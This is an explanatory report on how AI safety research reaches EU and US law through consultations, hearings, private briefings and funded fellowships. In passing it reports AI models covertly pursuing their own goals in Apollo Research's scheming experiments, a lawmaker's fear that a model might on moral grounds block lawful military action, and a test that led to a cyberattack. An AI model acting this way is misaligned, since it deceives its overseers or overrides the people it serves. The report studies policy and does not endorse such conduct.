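# How AI safety research reaches EU and US law, and where it is lost

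## How AI law is made in the EU and the US, and what counts as influence

AI safety research is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of it is technical, but some of it leads to legal recommendations about which models need rules, what their developers should have to test or disclose, and who should check the results. Legislators have taken up some of these questions. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models (models that can do many tasks and go into many products), with extra duties for the most capable ones. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, the most capable general models of their time.

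Researchers do not enact laws themselves, so their recommendations have to pass to the officials or legislators who write legal text. This step is the handoff. Procedure strongly affects when it happens and how much of a recommendation survives it.

### Research groups and their neighbours

A research group is an organisation that publishes research on AI risk or on how to govern it. Some are university centres, like Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Others are think tanks, which write mainly for policymakers. These include the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain, the Institute for Law & AI, and RAND, a much older American institution that also studies many other subjects. Evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Some nonprofits specialise in one area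 of research, such as Epoch AI, which tracks the computing power used to train models, and SaferAI, a French group that works on risk management.

Advocacy groups mainly campaign. PauseAI wants a halt to the development of the most powerful systems, and Encode, which began as a youth movement, lobbies for AI bills. Such groups may cite or even commission research, but they start with a policy demand. Research and advocacy groups can be closely linked. The Center for AI Safety publishes technical papers, while a sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, lobbies. Company policy teams work for the developers that the law would bind, so their employers have a financial interest in its wording. The teams know more than any outsider about what their companies' models can do, and evaluation organisations often depend on the same companies for access to those models.

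### The European Union

With few exceptions, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose an EU law. Before it does, anyone may respond to a "call for evidence", which is open for four weeks, and to a public consultation, which normally lasts twelve. Officials also write an impact assessment, which compares the possible courses of action, and the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a panel of Commission officials and outside experts, reviews it. This is probably the stage at which a research group can be heard with the least effort, since nobody yet has a text to defend. As the health NGO EPHA (2025) notes in a guide for contributors, responses to a call for evidence appear on a public web page, so anyone can later compare what a group asked for with what the Commission proposed. It is harder to learn what officials thought of a submission. The Commission's guidelines require only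 a factual summary within eight weeks of a public consultation, and Euronews (2026) published a case for adding clear replies to the most common arguments.

Research bodies are a small minority of those who respond to Commission consultations. When the Commission asked for views on its own law-making rules, it received 288 submissions, including 100 from business associations, 65 from NGOs and 11 from academic or research institutions, according to the European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026). Some research groups would register as NGOs, so 11 is a low estimate. Under the same document, the Commission now aims to consult the public only once on each initiative, and it may shorten the standard twelve-week consultation by up to six weeks if it is also consulting in other ways.

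The Commission can also skip the impact assessment and public consultation. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) covered three cases, on corporate sustainability, migrant smuggling and farm policy, in which the Commission cited urgency and omitted both steps. The Ombudsman found maladministration. In the sustainability case, the Commission's own departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the draft. None of the cases was about AI, but the rules on urgency apply to every field. The Commission has also kept an exemption for extreme cases, which lets it publish its written evidence up to three months after the proposal.

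Once the proposal is published, the Council and Parliament can each change it. In the Council, which represents national governments, a working party of national experts handles the technical points and the member states' ambassadors handle the political ones, according to the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure*. The governments often agree on a "general approach", their common position for the negotiation. In Parliament, a committee usually prepares the position, led by one member (the rapporteur), and the whole chamber votes on it by simple majority, according to the European Parliament. Outsiders can still comment on the Commission's website, and the Commission forwards the comments. It is more practical to send suggested wording to a member of Parliament who might table it, or to a civil servant in a national ministry.

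Neither Parliament nor the Council assesses the impact of its own amendments. In a 2026 document, the Commission complained that Parliament used to do so occasionally but has stopped, and that the Council never has. A new idea can therefore enter the law without an impact assessment, as the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models did. This can help a research group, but it can also help opponents who want an exemption.

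Negotiators for Parliament, the Council and the Commission then merge the two versions in trilogues, closed meetings that the EU treaties do not mention. Del Monte (2025), in *Understanding trilogue*, counts 973 of them between 2019 and 2024. The rapporteur leads for Parliament, alongside members from the other political groups, and the country that holds the rotating presidency leads for the Council. They work from a document with four columns, one for each institution's position and one for the compromise. Outsiders have no formal way to submit anything, and they have little official material to read because Parliament's rules do not provide for publishing the content of the talks. Members of Parliament can in principle amend the deal afterwards, but any change reopens the negotiation with the Council, so whatever is dropped from the compromise tends to stay out.

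The AI Act leaves much of its detail to documents written after adoption, including the European Commission's guidelines on how to apply it. According to the Commission's *Article 96* page, the Commission must involve the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, in writing these guidelines. The article does not require it to consult researchers, but the Commission held a public consultation in April and May 2025 on its guidelines for general-purpose models.

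Codes of practice let companies show that they comply. Under Article 56, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act, may invite model providers to help draw one up, while academics and civil society "may support the process" (text from artificialintelligenceact.eu). Researchers have been more closely involved in the drafting than that phrase suggests. Chairs and vice-chairs whom the office had picked for their expertise and independence wrote the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, with feedback from hundreds of participants. The office also advertised for academics and civil society groups to help draw up a later code, on the transparency of AI-generated content (European Commission, *Participate in the drawing-up of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

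EU law also relies on technical standards. Since 1985, EU product laws have often stated only "essential requirements" and left the detail to standards bodies, according to the European Ombudsman. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, drafts the standards for the AI Act. Experts apply through their national standards body, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Once the Commission has listed a standard in the EU's official journal, a product that meets the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirement. A researcher who gets a test method into such a standard may therefore affect companies' conduct as much as one who gets a clause into the Act, though the work is slow and few people follow it.

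### The United States

Any member of Congress can introduce a bill, and the member's staff usually write it with help from professional drafters. The bill goes to a committee, whose chair decides whether it gets a hearing and a markup, the session at which members vote on amendments. Most bills get neither. A bill that passes both chambers in identical form goes to the president, and only a two-thirds vote in each chamber can overturn a veto. Congress has no equivalent of the Commission's twelve-week consultation. Outsiders testify if a committee invites them, send written statements, and give staff draft wording, much of which never becomes public.

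The president can also act alone, by executive order. White House staff draft these orders, which direct federal agencies within the powers given by the Constitution and existing statutes. The next president can revoke them with a signature, and nobody outside government has a right to comment on a draft. Agencies write regulations and guidance. Before issuing a binding regulation, they must normally publish a draft, take comments from anyone and respond to the significant ones, so a research group can get a reasoned reply on the record, which it rarely gets elsewhere. Guidance does not bind companies in the way a regulation does, and agencies can usually issue it without inviting comments.

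State bills also go through committees, amendments and floor votes, but they go to a governor instead of the president. In California, an outside organisation can sponsor a bill, which often means that it supplied the idea or the first draft. Published committee analyses name the bill's sponsors, supporters and opponents. A bill can still fail after the legislature passes it. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, after heavy lobbying from the technology industry.

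New York's governor can negotiate changes to a bill after the legislature has passed it. MultiState, which follows state legislation, explains that the state constitution gives the governor ten days to decide on a bill, or thirty when the legislature is out of session, but by long custom legislators hold a bill back until the governor asks for it. A bill that passes in June can therefore wait until December 31. In the meantime the governor can bargain for a chapter amendment, a change that both sides agree on as a condition of signing and that the legislature passes afterwards as a separate law. These amendments range from technical fixes to serious weakening, and Governor Kathy Hochul has made them on roughly one in seven of the bills sent to her. By that point the public hearings are over, and anyone who wants to influence the bill has to persuade the governor's staff and a few legislative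 leaders.

### What can happen to a recommendation

Suppose a research group recommends that independent experts test every frontier model before its release. Lawmakers have adopted the recommendation if the final text requires such testing, even in different words. They have diluted it if the text only requires developers to say whether outsiders tested the model. They have ignored it if the text contains nothing on the subject, even if officials studied the idea and rejected it, because the label describes only the law. They have reversed it if the testing requirement became law but a later act removed it. A recommendation in a vetoed bill does not count as adopted, even though legislators passed the bill.

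These outcomes do not show what caused them. Legislators can adopt a recommendation that none of them has read, because someone else wanted the same thing. A group can also have had a large effect on a clause that was diluted, if the clause would not have existed without that group.

Research can also affect lawmakers when no one gives them a recommendation. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) sets out the American sociologist Carol Weiss's categories of how governments use research. Officials may apply a finding directly to a decision (instrumental use), change how they understand a problem and its possible solutions (conceptual use), or cite research to support a position (tactical use). The William T. Grant Foundation's *Using Research* applies the term "political use" to cases where officials had already made up their minds.

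Weiss thought direct use was rare. "Most studies appear to come and go without leaving any discernible mark," she wrote in the 1979 paper that AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarises. She listed several conditions that must all be met for direct use. Officials with the authority to act must face a well-defined decision that depends at least partly on information. The findings must be clear and well supported, fit the circumstances, reach the officials while they are still deciding, and not offend strong political interests.

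Weiss considered conceptual use far more common. Carrie Conaway, who has worked on linking research and education policy, approvingly quotes a line from 1977 that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". A legislator who has come to see the largest AI models as a separate class with their own risks may owe that view to research without being able to name a paper. But nobody checks ideas that spread this way, and Weiss warned that oversimplified or wrong ones spread too, with a result she called "endarkenment".

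The political scientist William Gormley, whom the National Research Council quotes, believes that officials use science more often as justification, to reinforce an opinion, than to form one. The Council is less pessimistic about this than many scientists are. It notes that once an official argues from evidence, opponents find it harder to ignore that evidence or leave it unchallenged. It is still hard to credit a paper with a law because, as the Council concedes, the categories blur and officials themselves probably could not say which kind of use they were making.

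### Evidence of influence

A group influenced a law if the law would have read differently without the group's involvement. Nobody can rerun the negotiation to check, so claims of influence rest on indirect evidence of varying quality.

Matching text is the best single piece of evidence of influence. If a group publishes an unusual definition and the same words appear in a bill some months later, coincidence is unlikely, and anyone can check the dates. But the match has to be distinctive. When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a frontier-model bill, in June 2025, the text gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Even if a paper had already recommended 72 hours, the match would be weak evidence of influence. MultiState observes that the deadline resembles those for reporting cybersecurity breaches, so the figure in both the paper and the bill could have come from there.

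Official acknowledgement is somewhat weaker evidence. A committee report or a governor's statement that names a piece of research confirms that the research reached officials. But, as Weiss described, officials have a motive to cite respectable work in support of decisions they made on other grounds. An acknowledgement combined with distinctive matching text is about the strongest evidence available.

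The next strongest evidence is a participant's own account. For trilogues and private meetings, it is sometimes the only evidence, and it can reveal what no document records, such as who proposed a sentence and who resisted it. But faulty memory and vanity make it less reliable. An account deserves more weight when it runs against the speaker's interest, for example when a lobbyist who fought a clause says that a rival's paper kept it in the text.

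Timing alone is almost no evidence that research influenced a law. The political scientist Chinnu Parinandi, who co-wrote a study of 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022, looked for signs that states were copying one another. He explains in the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025) that the usual statistical test can mistake two states taking up the same problem at the same time for copying. His own test found no significant sign of copying. A research paper and a similar bill that appears two months later may likewise be separate responses to the same problem.

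Research groups have reasons to claim more influence than such evidence supports. Funders want to see results, and a reputation for influence helps a group get further meetings. Groups also have little incentive to publish the recommendations that had no effect, so their record looks better than it is. American charities have some reason to claim less, because tax law limits how much they may lobby. Critics overstate influence too, because an opponent who can present a bill as the work of a small, well-funded network has less need to argue about what the bill says. A group and its fiercest critics may therefore both say that the group wrote the law, and their agreement should not count as corroboration.

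## Consultations, hearings and private briefings

A research group can take a recommendation to officials by answering a consultation, testifying at a hearing or asking for a meeting. Anyone can answer a consultation, though respondents rarely find out how officials used their answer. Testifying at a hearing requires an invitation. Meetings are easier to get than newcomers tend to expect, but outsiders know about them mostly from the groups that held them.

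### Written consultations

In the summer of 2024, before work began on the Code of Practice, the European Commission's *Have Your Say on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI* asked model providers, companies that build on their models, civil society, rights holders and academics for their views on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission (2024) reported almost 430 submissions, which the chairs and vice-chairs of the code's working groups were responsible for synthesising. The Commission's AI Office, which ran the consultation, presented initial results at the code's opening meeting, which nearly 1,000 people attended online.

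To see whose points the drafters took up, researchers have to compare the individual submissions with the finished code, because a summary of 430 submissions cannot show this. The Commission was slow to release them. Robert Gorwa, a researcher at the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, asked for all of them in January 2025 in *Consultation on 'Trustworthy General-Purpose AI'*, a request under the EU's access-to-documents law. The Commission missed its first deadline and then the extended one. Gorwa cut his request down to the 22 submissions from model providers and sent two reminders before the Commission answered with two batches of attachments. He pointed out that everyone who used the online survey had already agreed that the Commission could publish their contribution.

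By that count, providers sent only about one in twenty submissions. That share probably understates their influence, because the European Commission says the chairs also heard from them later in dedicated workshops.

The AI Office did commission the Brussels think tank CEPS to analyse another consultation, which asked 88 questions about the definition of an AI system and prohibited uses (CEPS, 2025). Industry organisations and companies that provide or use AI made up over 47% of respondents, and ordinary citizens less than 6%. CEPS warned that the responses might not represent everyone with an interest in the rules. Its job was to summarise the answers, not to trace which of them reached the guidelines.

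In April 2025 the European Commission opened a month-long consultation on its guidelines for general-purpose AI models. Its announcement, *Commission seeks input to clarify rules for general-purpose AI models* (2025), asked for "practical experience", and the consultation included draft thresholds. The Commission proposed to presume that a model was general-purpose if it could generate text or images and its training had used more than 10²² FLOP (arithmetic operations). A company that modified someone else's model would take on a provider's duties if the modification used more than about a third of that amount.

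*The EU Is Asking for Feedback on Frontier AI Regulation* (2025), a post on a forum popular with AI safety researchers, urged them to respond. It asked them to address whether training compute was a good proxy for risk, and which "interpretability audits", or checks on a model's internal workings, should count as reducing it. A commenter whose organisation had supported the Code of Practice disagreed in part, writing that safety was not under-represented in the EU and that interpretability techniques were not yet good enough for the code to make them mandatory. The objection about interpretability would apply to a lot of safety research, because companies must be able to carry out a legal duty and officials must be able to check it, and many promising methods do not yet allow this.

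American requests for information can draw far more responses. In February 2025 the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what should go into the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and it received more than 10,000 comments. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that pressed Congress for binding safety rules, used its comment to ask for mandatory third-party national security audits, according to its *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress*. The plan, published that July, did not require them, so this recommendation counts as ignored. The office did not have to explain the omission to the group, because it had asked for ideas and had not proposed a regulation.

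### Hearings

A witness before Congress normally submits a written statement, summarises it in about five minutes and then takes questions. The written statement goes into the public record, where committee staff can consult it later. The committee chooses the witnesses, so a group that nobody on the committee knows is unlikely to be invited.

In July 2023 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Part of his written testimony covered the basics (Russell, 2023). He explained that the danger from AI lies in its competence, much as a chess player's problem is that the program plays better. He also described Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which had learned to beat its creator and appeared on television in 1956. A senator who followed the argument might see AI differently but would not yet have anything to enact, so this part of the testimony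 is closer to what Carol Weiss called conceptual use than to lawmaking.

Two months later Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal published a one-page framework for AI legislation. Jason Green-Lowe, the Center for AI Policy's executive director, complained in 2025 that they had never published a bill that filled in the details. In the autumn of 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed "AI Insight Forums", where senators heard from company heads, academics and civil society groups. The forums led to a policy roadmap in May 2024, which left the bills to the committees. Four other senators turned a two-page framework into a bill in December 2024. According to Green-Lowe, the bill dealt only with misuse related to weapons of mass destruction and left out the risk that an AI system might itself act against human interests.

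Members now hear about AI in less formal settings too. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report on the website of the Office of Rep. Min, describes a roundtable that a House subcommittee held with outside experts in April 2026. One member worried that federal workers were giving chatbots sensitive data. Another asked whether it should be illegal to use a person's likeness in AI-generated pornography, and a third feared that a model might, on moral grounds, stop the military from taking lethal action. SecurityWeek reported that Spencer Overton, a law professor, told members that constituents were looking for them, "not for companies, to step up and protect them". A research group probably could not have prepared one recommendation for that meeting, and could at most have helped members tell the problems apart.

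By September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders was planning a bipartisan briefing for his colleagues on AI's "extraordinary dangers", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Hawley had sent OpenAI 16 questions about a test that led to a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Letters like this can help researchers, who have no power to demand such information from a company.

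Private meetings can also lead to hearings. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* credits the advocacy group's work with leading to a series of hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament. Two people from ControlAI testified, as did researchers and campaigners from other AI safety organisations.

### Private briefings

*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* describes dozens of meetings Akash held in 2023, when he was at the Center for AI Safety. He got many of them by sending one short email to technology policy staff. Most of the people he met were legislative assistants and correspondents, who rank below an office's legislative director. But in some offices even an intern has real influence if the member trusts that intern on the subject.

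The Center for AI Policy called itself a research organisation in its press releases, but its stated mission was to convince Congress to pass strong safety laws, so it was an advocacy group in practice. Green-Lowe reports that it held 406 congressional meetings in under two years, with about six full-time staff on average. It tried to see most of the people responsible for AI policy in both chambers for half an hour every quarter. To meet new congressional staff, it also ran panels on subjects they already cared about, such as music or agriculture. A panel on education included an award-winning teacher, a start-up director, a software trade association's policy manager and a think-tank researcher.

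The group's main request was a model bill, the Responsible AI Act, which would have required private audits of the most advanced models and set up a small federal office that could block a release if it was not satisfied with the audit. To appeal to Republicans, a second version in April 2025 relied more on auditors and less on bureaucracy. Congress passed neither. Green-Lowe's best evidence of influence is that three offices accepted his group's edits to their own bills, for example to give a safety office more power or keep its officials financially independent. None of those bills passed, and he does not name the offices because that would break Washington's norms, so outsiders cannot compare the wording before and after the edits. He wrote the account as an appeal for donations when the group was 30 days from closing, which gave him a strong reason to present its record favorably.

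ControlAI, which wants a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI, has published figures mainly about Britain. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez (2025) describes sending cold emails and repeated follow-ups, giving each parliamentarian a 45-minute briefing, usually with a colleague, and asking them to support a public statement. The statement cites warnings that AI could cause human extinction and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers she had met supported it, although people had told her at the start that none would.

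García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the number of introductory briefings had reached 140 by February 2026. Parliamentarians attended all but 14, which were with staff only. Members of the House of Commons made up 42% of the sample, peers 35% and members of the devolved legislatures 22%. The number of supporters had passed 100 by then, and she says support came more easily after the first 40 or 50 names, because supporters introduced colleagues and signing seemed less risky. She also mentions deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development, which could have persuaded some lawmakers without any briefing.

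lgonza (2026), in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, and a co-author put the number of supporters at 125 by May 2026 and the success rate at about one in two. They compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranked it at or near the top for speed of recruitment. They belong to a community that collaborates with ControlAI, took part of their data from the group and let it comment on their draft, all of which they disclose. The success rate has a further problem, which is that it covers only lawmakers who agreed to meet. Someone who answers an email about extinction is probably more open to the subject than someone who deletes it.

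Supporting a statement also commits a lawmaker to very little legal detail. ControlAI came closest to legal text in March 2026, when MPs tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. A ControlAI supporter had drafted the amendment with the organisation's input. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The Commons had not considered it when lgonza wrote.

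In the United States, ControlAI has briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025 and asks for a global prohibition on superintelligence. According to lgonza, little more than one full-time employee did this work, briefing 18 members in person, as well as staff in more than 90 offices.

These accounts are good evidence that small groups can get meetings, but not that the meetings influence law, because none compares the briefed offices with similar offices that had no briefing. Lawmakers' politeness also makes influence harder to judge. García Martínez found that parliamentarians and their staff almost never say that a meeting wasted their time, so she discounts compliments and looks for actions, such as an introduction to a colleague.

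### What legislative staff can use

British MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom deal mostly with constituents' problems. García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI. American legislators have a similar problem on a larger scale. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* counts 1,346 AI bills in 48 states in a single year. It quotes Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, on the shortage of technical talent, "especially on the right".

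A typical research paper does not suit these readers. It describes a risk, compares several possible responses and ends by recommending that governments consider, say, monitoring large computing clusters. A drafter would still have to decide which department does the monitoring, how large a cluster must be to be covered, what its owner must report and the penalty for not reporting. Congressional staff often asked the Center for AI Policy which department would run its proposed office. The group learned from talking to NIST, the federal standards agency, that NIST did not want enforcement work, which a literature review would probably not have shown. The group therefore concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new office.

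Proposals also need to suit the institution they are for. Serena Booth, a computer scientist who worked for a Senate committee on a fellowship, starts her lessons in *Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor in the United States Senate* with the difference between legislation and regulation. A detailed testing protocol may be wrong for a statute but right for the agency that applies it.

Some research comes in a form that drafters can use. Stanford researchers defined "foundation models" as models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks, and the European Parliament largely followed their definition in its 2023 position on the AI Act, as Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* notes. A threshold is usable if it comes with a number and a way to measure it. An amendment already in legal form is even easier to use. During the trilogues on the AI Act, Meta sent member states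 a 134-page table laid out like the negotiators' four-column document. Meta put its own wording, with reasons, in the column meant for the compromise, so an official who agreed with a line could copy it. Few research groups have the staff to produce anything similar.

Legislative staff also need political information. One of the questions Green-Lowe heard most often was what some other group thought of his proposal, since few offices want to back a bill that will fail. Lawmakers also need arguments they can repeat. When García Martínez uses Apollo Research's 2024 experiments on scheming, in which AI models covertly pursued goals of their own, she points to a video of under two minutes and an article in *The Times* rather than the paper. She also brings press cuttings, which parliamentarians often ask to keep. This coverage depends on the research, but few of the people the research influences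 will have seen the paper.

Researchers in other fields have noticed that AI safety proposals tend to reach policymakers. Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025), in *Interactive AI and Human Behavior*, report on a British workshop of 13 academics, regulators and people from think tanks, civil society and business. Participants credited the safety community with three habits: offering numbers, such as scores from model evaluations; recommending specific steps, such as red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave; and proposing additions to existing rules instead of new regimes.

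This explanation fits what drafters seem to want, but the evidence for it is thin. The workshop was small, and its examples of success were safety institutes and international summits, which don't show that a recommendation became law. Pi and colleagues acknowledge that the public's existing fascination with existential risk may also have helped. They also note criticism that benchmarks miss credible risks, and one participant had found that anecdotes made evidence more compelling. ControlAI's experience does not fit the pattern well either, because the statement that lawmakers signed relies on expert warnings and includes no numbers or specific steps in its call for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

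A figure that is easy to repeat can also be wrong. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, argue that AI researchers publish too fast and check too little for policymakers to know which findings to trust. Annual publications in information and computer science grew by 72% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 12–34% in the six other fields they list. They recommend that researchers register their hypotheses before an experiment, use larger samples and publish negative results.

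Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams take their cautionary example from economics. In 2010 Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that growth fell by about two percentage points once a country's external debt reached 60% of GDP. Governments cited the paper in support of austerity, and other researchers later found errors in its calculations. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams add that some people link the paper to a eurozone treaty with a 60% debt limit. That link is doubtful, because the EU had already adopted a 60% limit in the Maastricht Treaty of 1992. Their broader warning still seems to apply to AI research, although they do not identify an AI law that rests on a finding someone later failed to reproduce.

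### Who gets the meetings

In *Byte by byte*, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, counted 97 meetings on AI between senior European Commission officials and outsiders in 2023. Companies and trade associations had 84 of them, including ten for Google. Civil society organisations had twelve, and academics or research institutes had one.

For Parliament, the group used data the website Parltrack had collected by 12 October 2023. It counted a meeting as about AI if the title or a related field mentioned AI in any language, and sorted the lobbyists using public information. It found 277 such meetings in 2023. Two-thirds were with industry, up from 56% in 2019–2022, while civil society's share fell from 13% to about 10%.

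Industry's share of meetings works out at 87% from the Commission figures in *Byte by byte*. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) later gave 78% for the same year, without explaining its method. The most likely reason for the difference is that the first count ended before the year did. Companies had a large majority of the meetings on either figure, but both count only registered meetings with the top of the Commission, not those with the lower-ranking officials who do much of the drafting. Some research groups may also be counted as civil society, in which case the single meeting listed as academic understates researchers' access.

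Corporate Europe Observatory's own account of the AI Act suggests that some meetings mattered more than others, which a simple count doesn't show. The group says two European start-ups, Mistral AI (which had 22 employees at the time) and Aleph Alpha, "tipped the scales" through the French and German governments, even though the big American companies had far more meetings in Brussels.

lgonza calculates from ministers' published disclosures that Britain's technology department heard 8.7 industry voices on AI for every voice from outside industry between late 2024 and the end of 2025. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings with the department, while all the non-industry groups together had 28. In the United States, Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon employed 299 federal lobbyists between them in 2024, according to figures that García Martínez quotes. Those lobbyists also worked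 on tax, competition and other issues, so the total is weak evidence of how much the companies lobbied on AI.

Unequal access does not prove regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the industry they are supposed to control. Ministers have good reasons to meet the companies they may regulate. For a 2024 study, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how capture might happen. Fifteen pointed to agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems governments consider, and thirteen to direct advocacy. Ten mentioned academic capture, in which industry money or access affects what researchers study and conclude. These are opinions about how influence works, not measurements of it, but a count of meetings would miss most of what the experts describe.

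Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams identify another risk of regulatory capture. If officials cannot tell reliable AI research from unreliable research, they may depend on companies that know more about their own models and can choose what to disclose. Independent researchers could reduce that dependence, but some of them rely on the same companies. Corporate Europe Observatory cites earlier findings that a significant number of European AI experts receive money from large technology companies. At the time, those companies were lobbying to remove independent experts from the AI Act's checks on foundation models.

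## Researchers placed in government, and who pays for them

A fellow on a legislator's staff attends meetings that outside groups have to request. The fellow can brief the member, prepare questions for a hearing and suggest an amendment when the office needs one. In Washington, a nonprofit funded by philanthropists often pays the fellow. Some of these philanthropists also fund research on AI risk, which is why critics see placements as a way for donors to write policy.

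### How a placement works

The Horizon Institute for Public Service places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies with host organisations. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces Horizon's call for applications for 2027. Recruits train part-time from January to March, look for a host with Horizon's help in April and May, and usually start work in the summer. Horizon pays a base salary of $130,000 to fellows and at least $190,000 to senior fellows, who typically have 12 years' experience. Both serve for a year and may renew for a second. Junior fellows earn $78,000, serve for six months and can go only to think tanks. Horizon states that the host fully supervises and directs the fellow's work.

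More than 80 fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service had taken up full-time placements since 2022, and Horizon was adding 35 in 2026, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate Accelerator Fellowship*. Horizon says over 90% of its alumni have gone on to full-time jobs in policy and government.

TechCongress is older and places people only in Congress, where it has sent 130 fellows since 2016, according to its *About Us*. Its *Application & Fellowship Resources* gives terms of about 11 months for early-career fellows and up to 13 months for mid-career fellows, including three weeks of training and about three weeks of interviews with possible hosts. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 fellows for 2026, nine of whom have AI in their portfolios. Eight work for Democrats, six work for Republicans, and one is helping to modernise the House Appropriations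 Committee.

Fellows' duties include writing legislation and preparing hearings and markups, according to TechCongress's recruitment call (2026). Fellows also write oversight letters and advise permanent staff. TechCongress warns applicants that fellows rarely get a law passed during their term, but fellows tend to work in offices that deal with their subject. In an evaluation of the programme, David Shorr concluded that the member's committee assignments explained seven in ten of the sampled offices' decisions to take a fellow.

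A fellow who already knows the research can turn a recommendation into an amendment without waiting for a think tank to work out which department should enforce it. But the amendment carries the legislator's name, so the public record rarely shows whether a fellow wrote it or where the idea came from.

By the end of 2025, 35 of TechCongress's 130 fellows had become congressional staffers, according to its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). One of them, Connor Sandagata, now advises Senator Cynthia Lummis on AI and export controls. TechCongress says on one page that over two-thirds of all alumni stay in the "public sector", but on another it estimates that a third stay in government, a third join civil society groups or think tanks, and a third return to industry in more policy-oriented roles. These figures are roughly consistent only if the "public sector" includes civil society groups and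 think tanks.

### Rules on money and conflicts

TechCongress accepts no money from companies and lets no funder supply more than 25% of its budget. Its fellows sign a statement that they have no conflicts of interest, and the statement also covers the financial interests of their partners and dependents. Fellows must follow House and Senate ethics rules and may have to file a financial disclosure.

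Horizon depends more heavily on a few donors. It started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are Open Philanthropy's main funders, and their other foundation, Good Ventures, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Open Philanthropy has been a main funder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and often ranks AI catastrophe among the most serious problems.

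The money is not always easy to trace. The largest 2024 grants to Horizon listed in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, are $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, which let people give without being named in the filing. The stated purpose of the $7.5 million grant was "health". Horizon has also made grants, including $240,000 to TechCongress, according to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. That grant may well fall within TechCongress's 25% cap, but the cap applies to each direct funder and doesn't identify where that funder's money came from.

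### Placements in Brussels

The EU AI Office relies much less on private money, because the European Commission pays most of the office's staff. In 2024 the Commission advertised fixed-term contracts for technology specialists, as part of a plan for an office of about 140 people. Those it hired came under EU staff rules. The Commission also pays graduate trainees a monthly grant for five months, which is long enough to learn how a unit works but probably too short to take charge of a text.

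Seconded national experts come closer to the American model. Their employer, usually a national ministry or agency, continues to pay their salary, and the Commission adds an allowance. The first term lasts up to two years, and the total is normally capped at four. The Commission's rules require them to act only in its interest during the secondment. Any competing loyalty is more likely to be to a government that votes in the Council than to a donor. Philanthropic donors mostly fund an earlier stage, through programmes like the Talos Fellowship, which trains people for careers in European AI policy and places many of them in think tanks.

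### RAND and Executive Order 14110

The best-documented dispute over donors and AI policy concerns a think tank's help with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 of the order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require developers of the most powerful models to report to the federal government.

A company that was training such a model, or intended to, had to report its training activities and how it protected them from sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who owned and held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make a model work), how it secured them, and the results of red-team tests. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. The duties for models initially applied above 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. Companies did not need permission to train or release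 a model.

In December 2023, Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported in *Think Tank Tied to Tech Billionaires Played Key Role in Biden's AI Order* that RAND had helped write President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND's senior information scientist, Jeff Alstott, and other staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in Section 4, according to Senator Ted Cruz's summary of the article in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). Shortly before Biden signed the order, RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action", according to the Washington Examiner.

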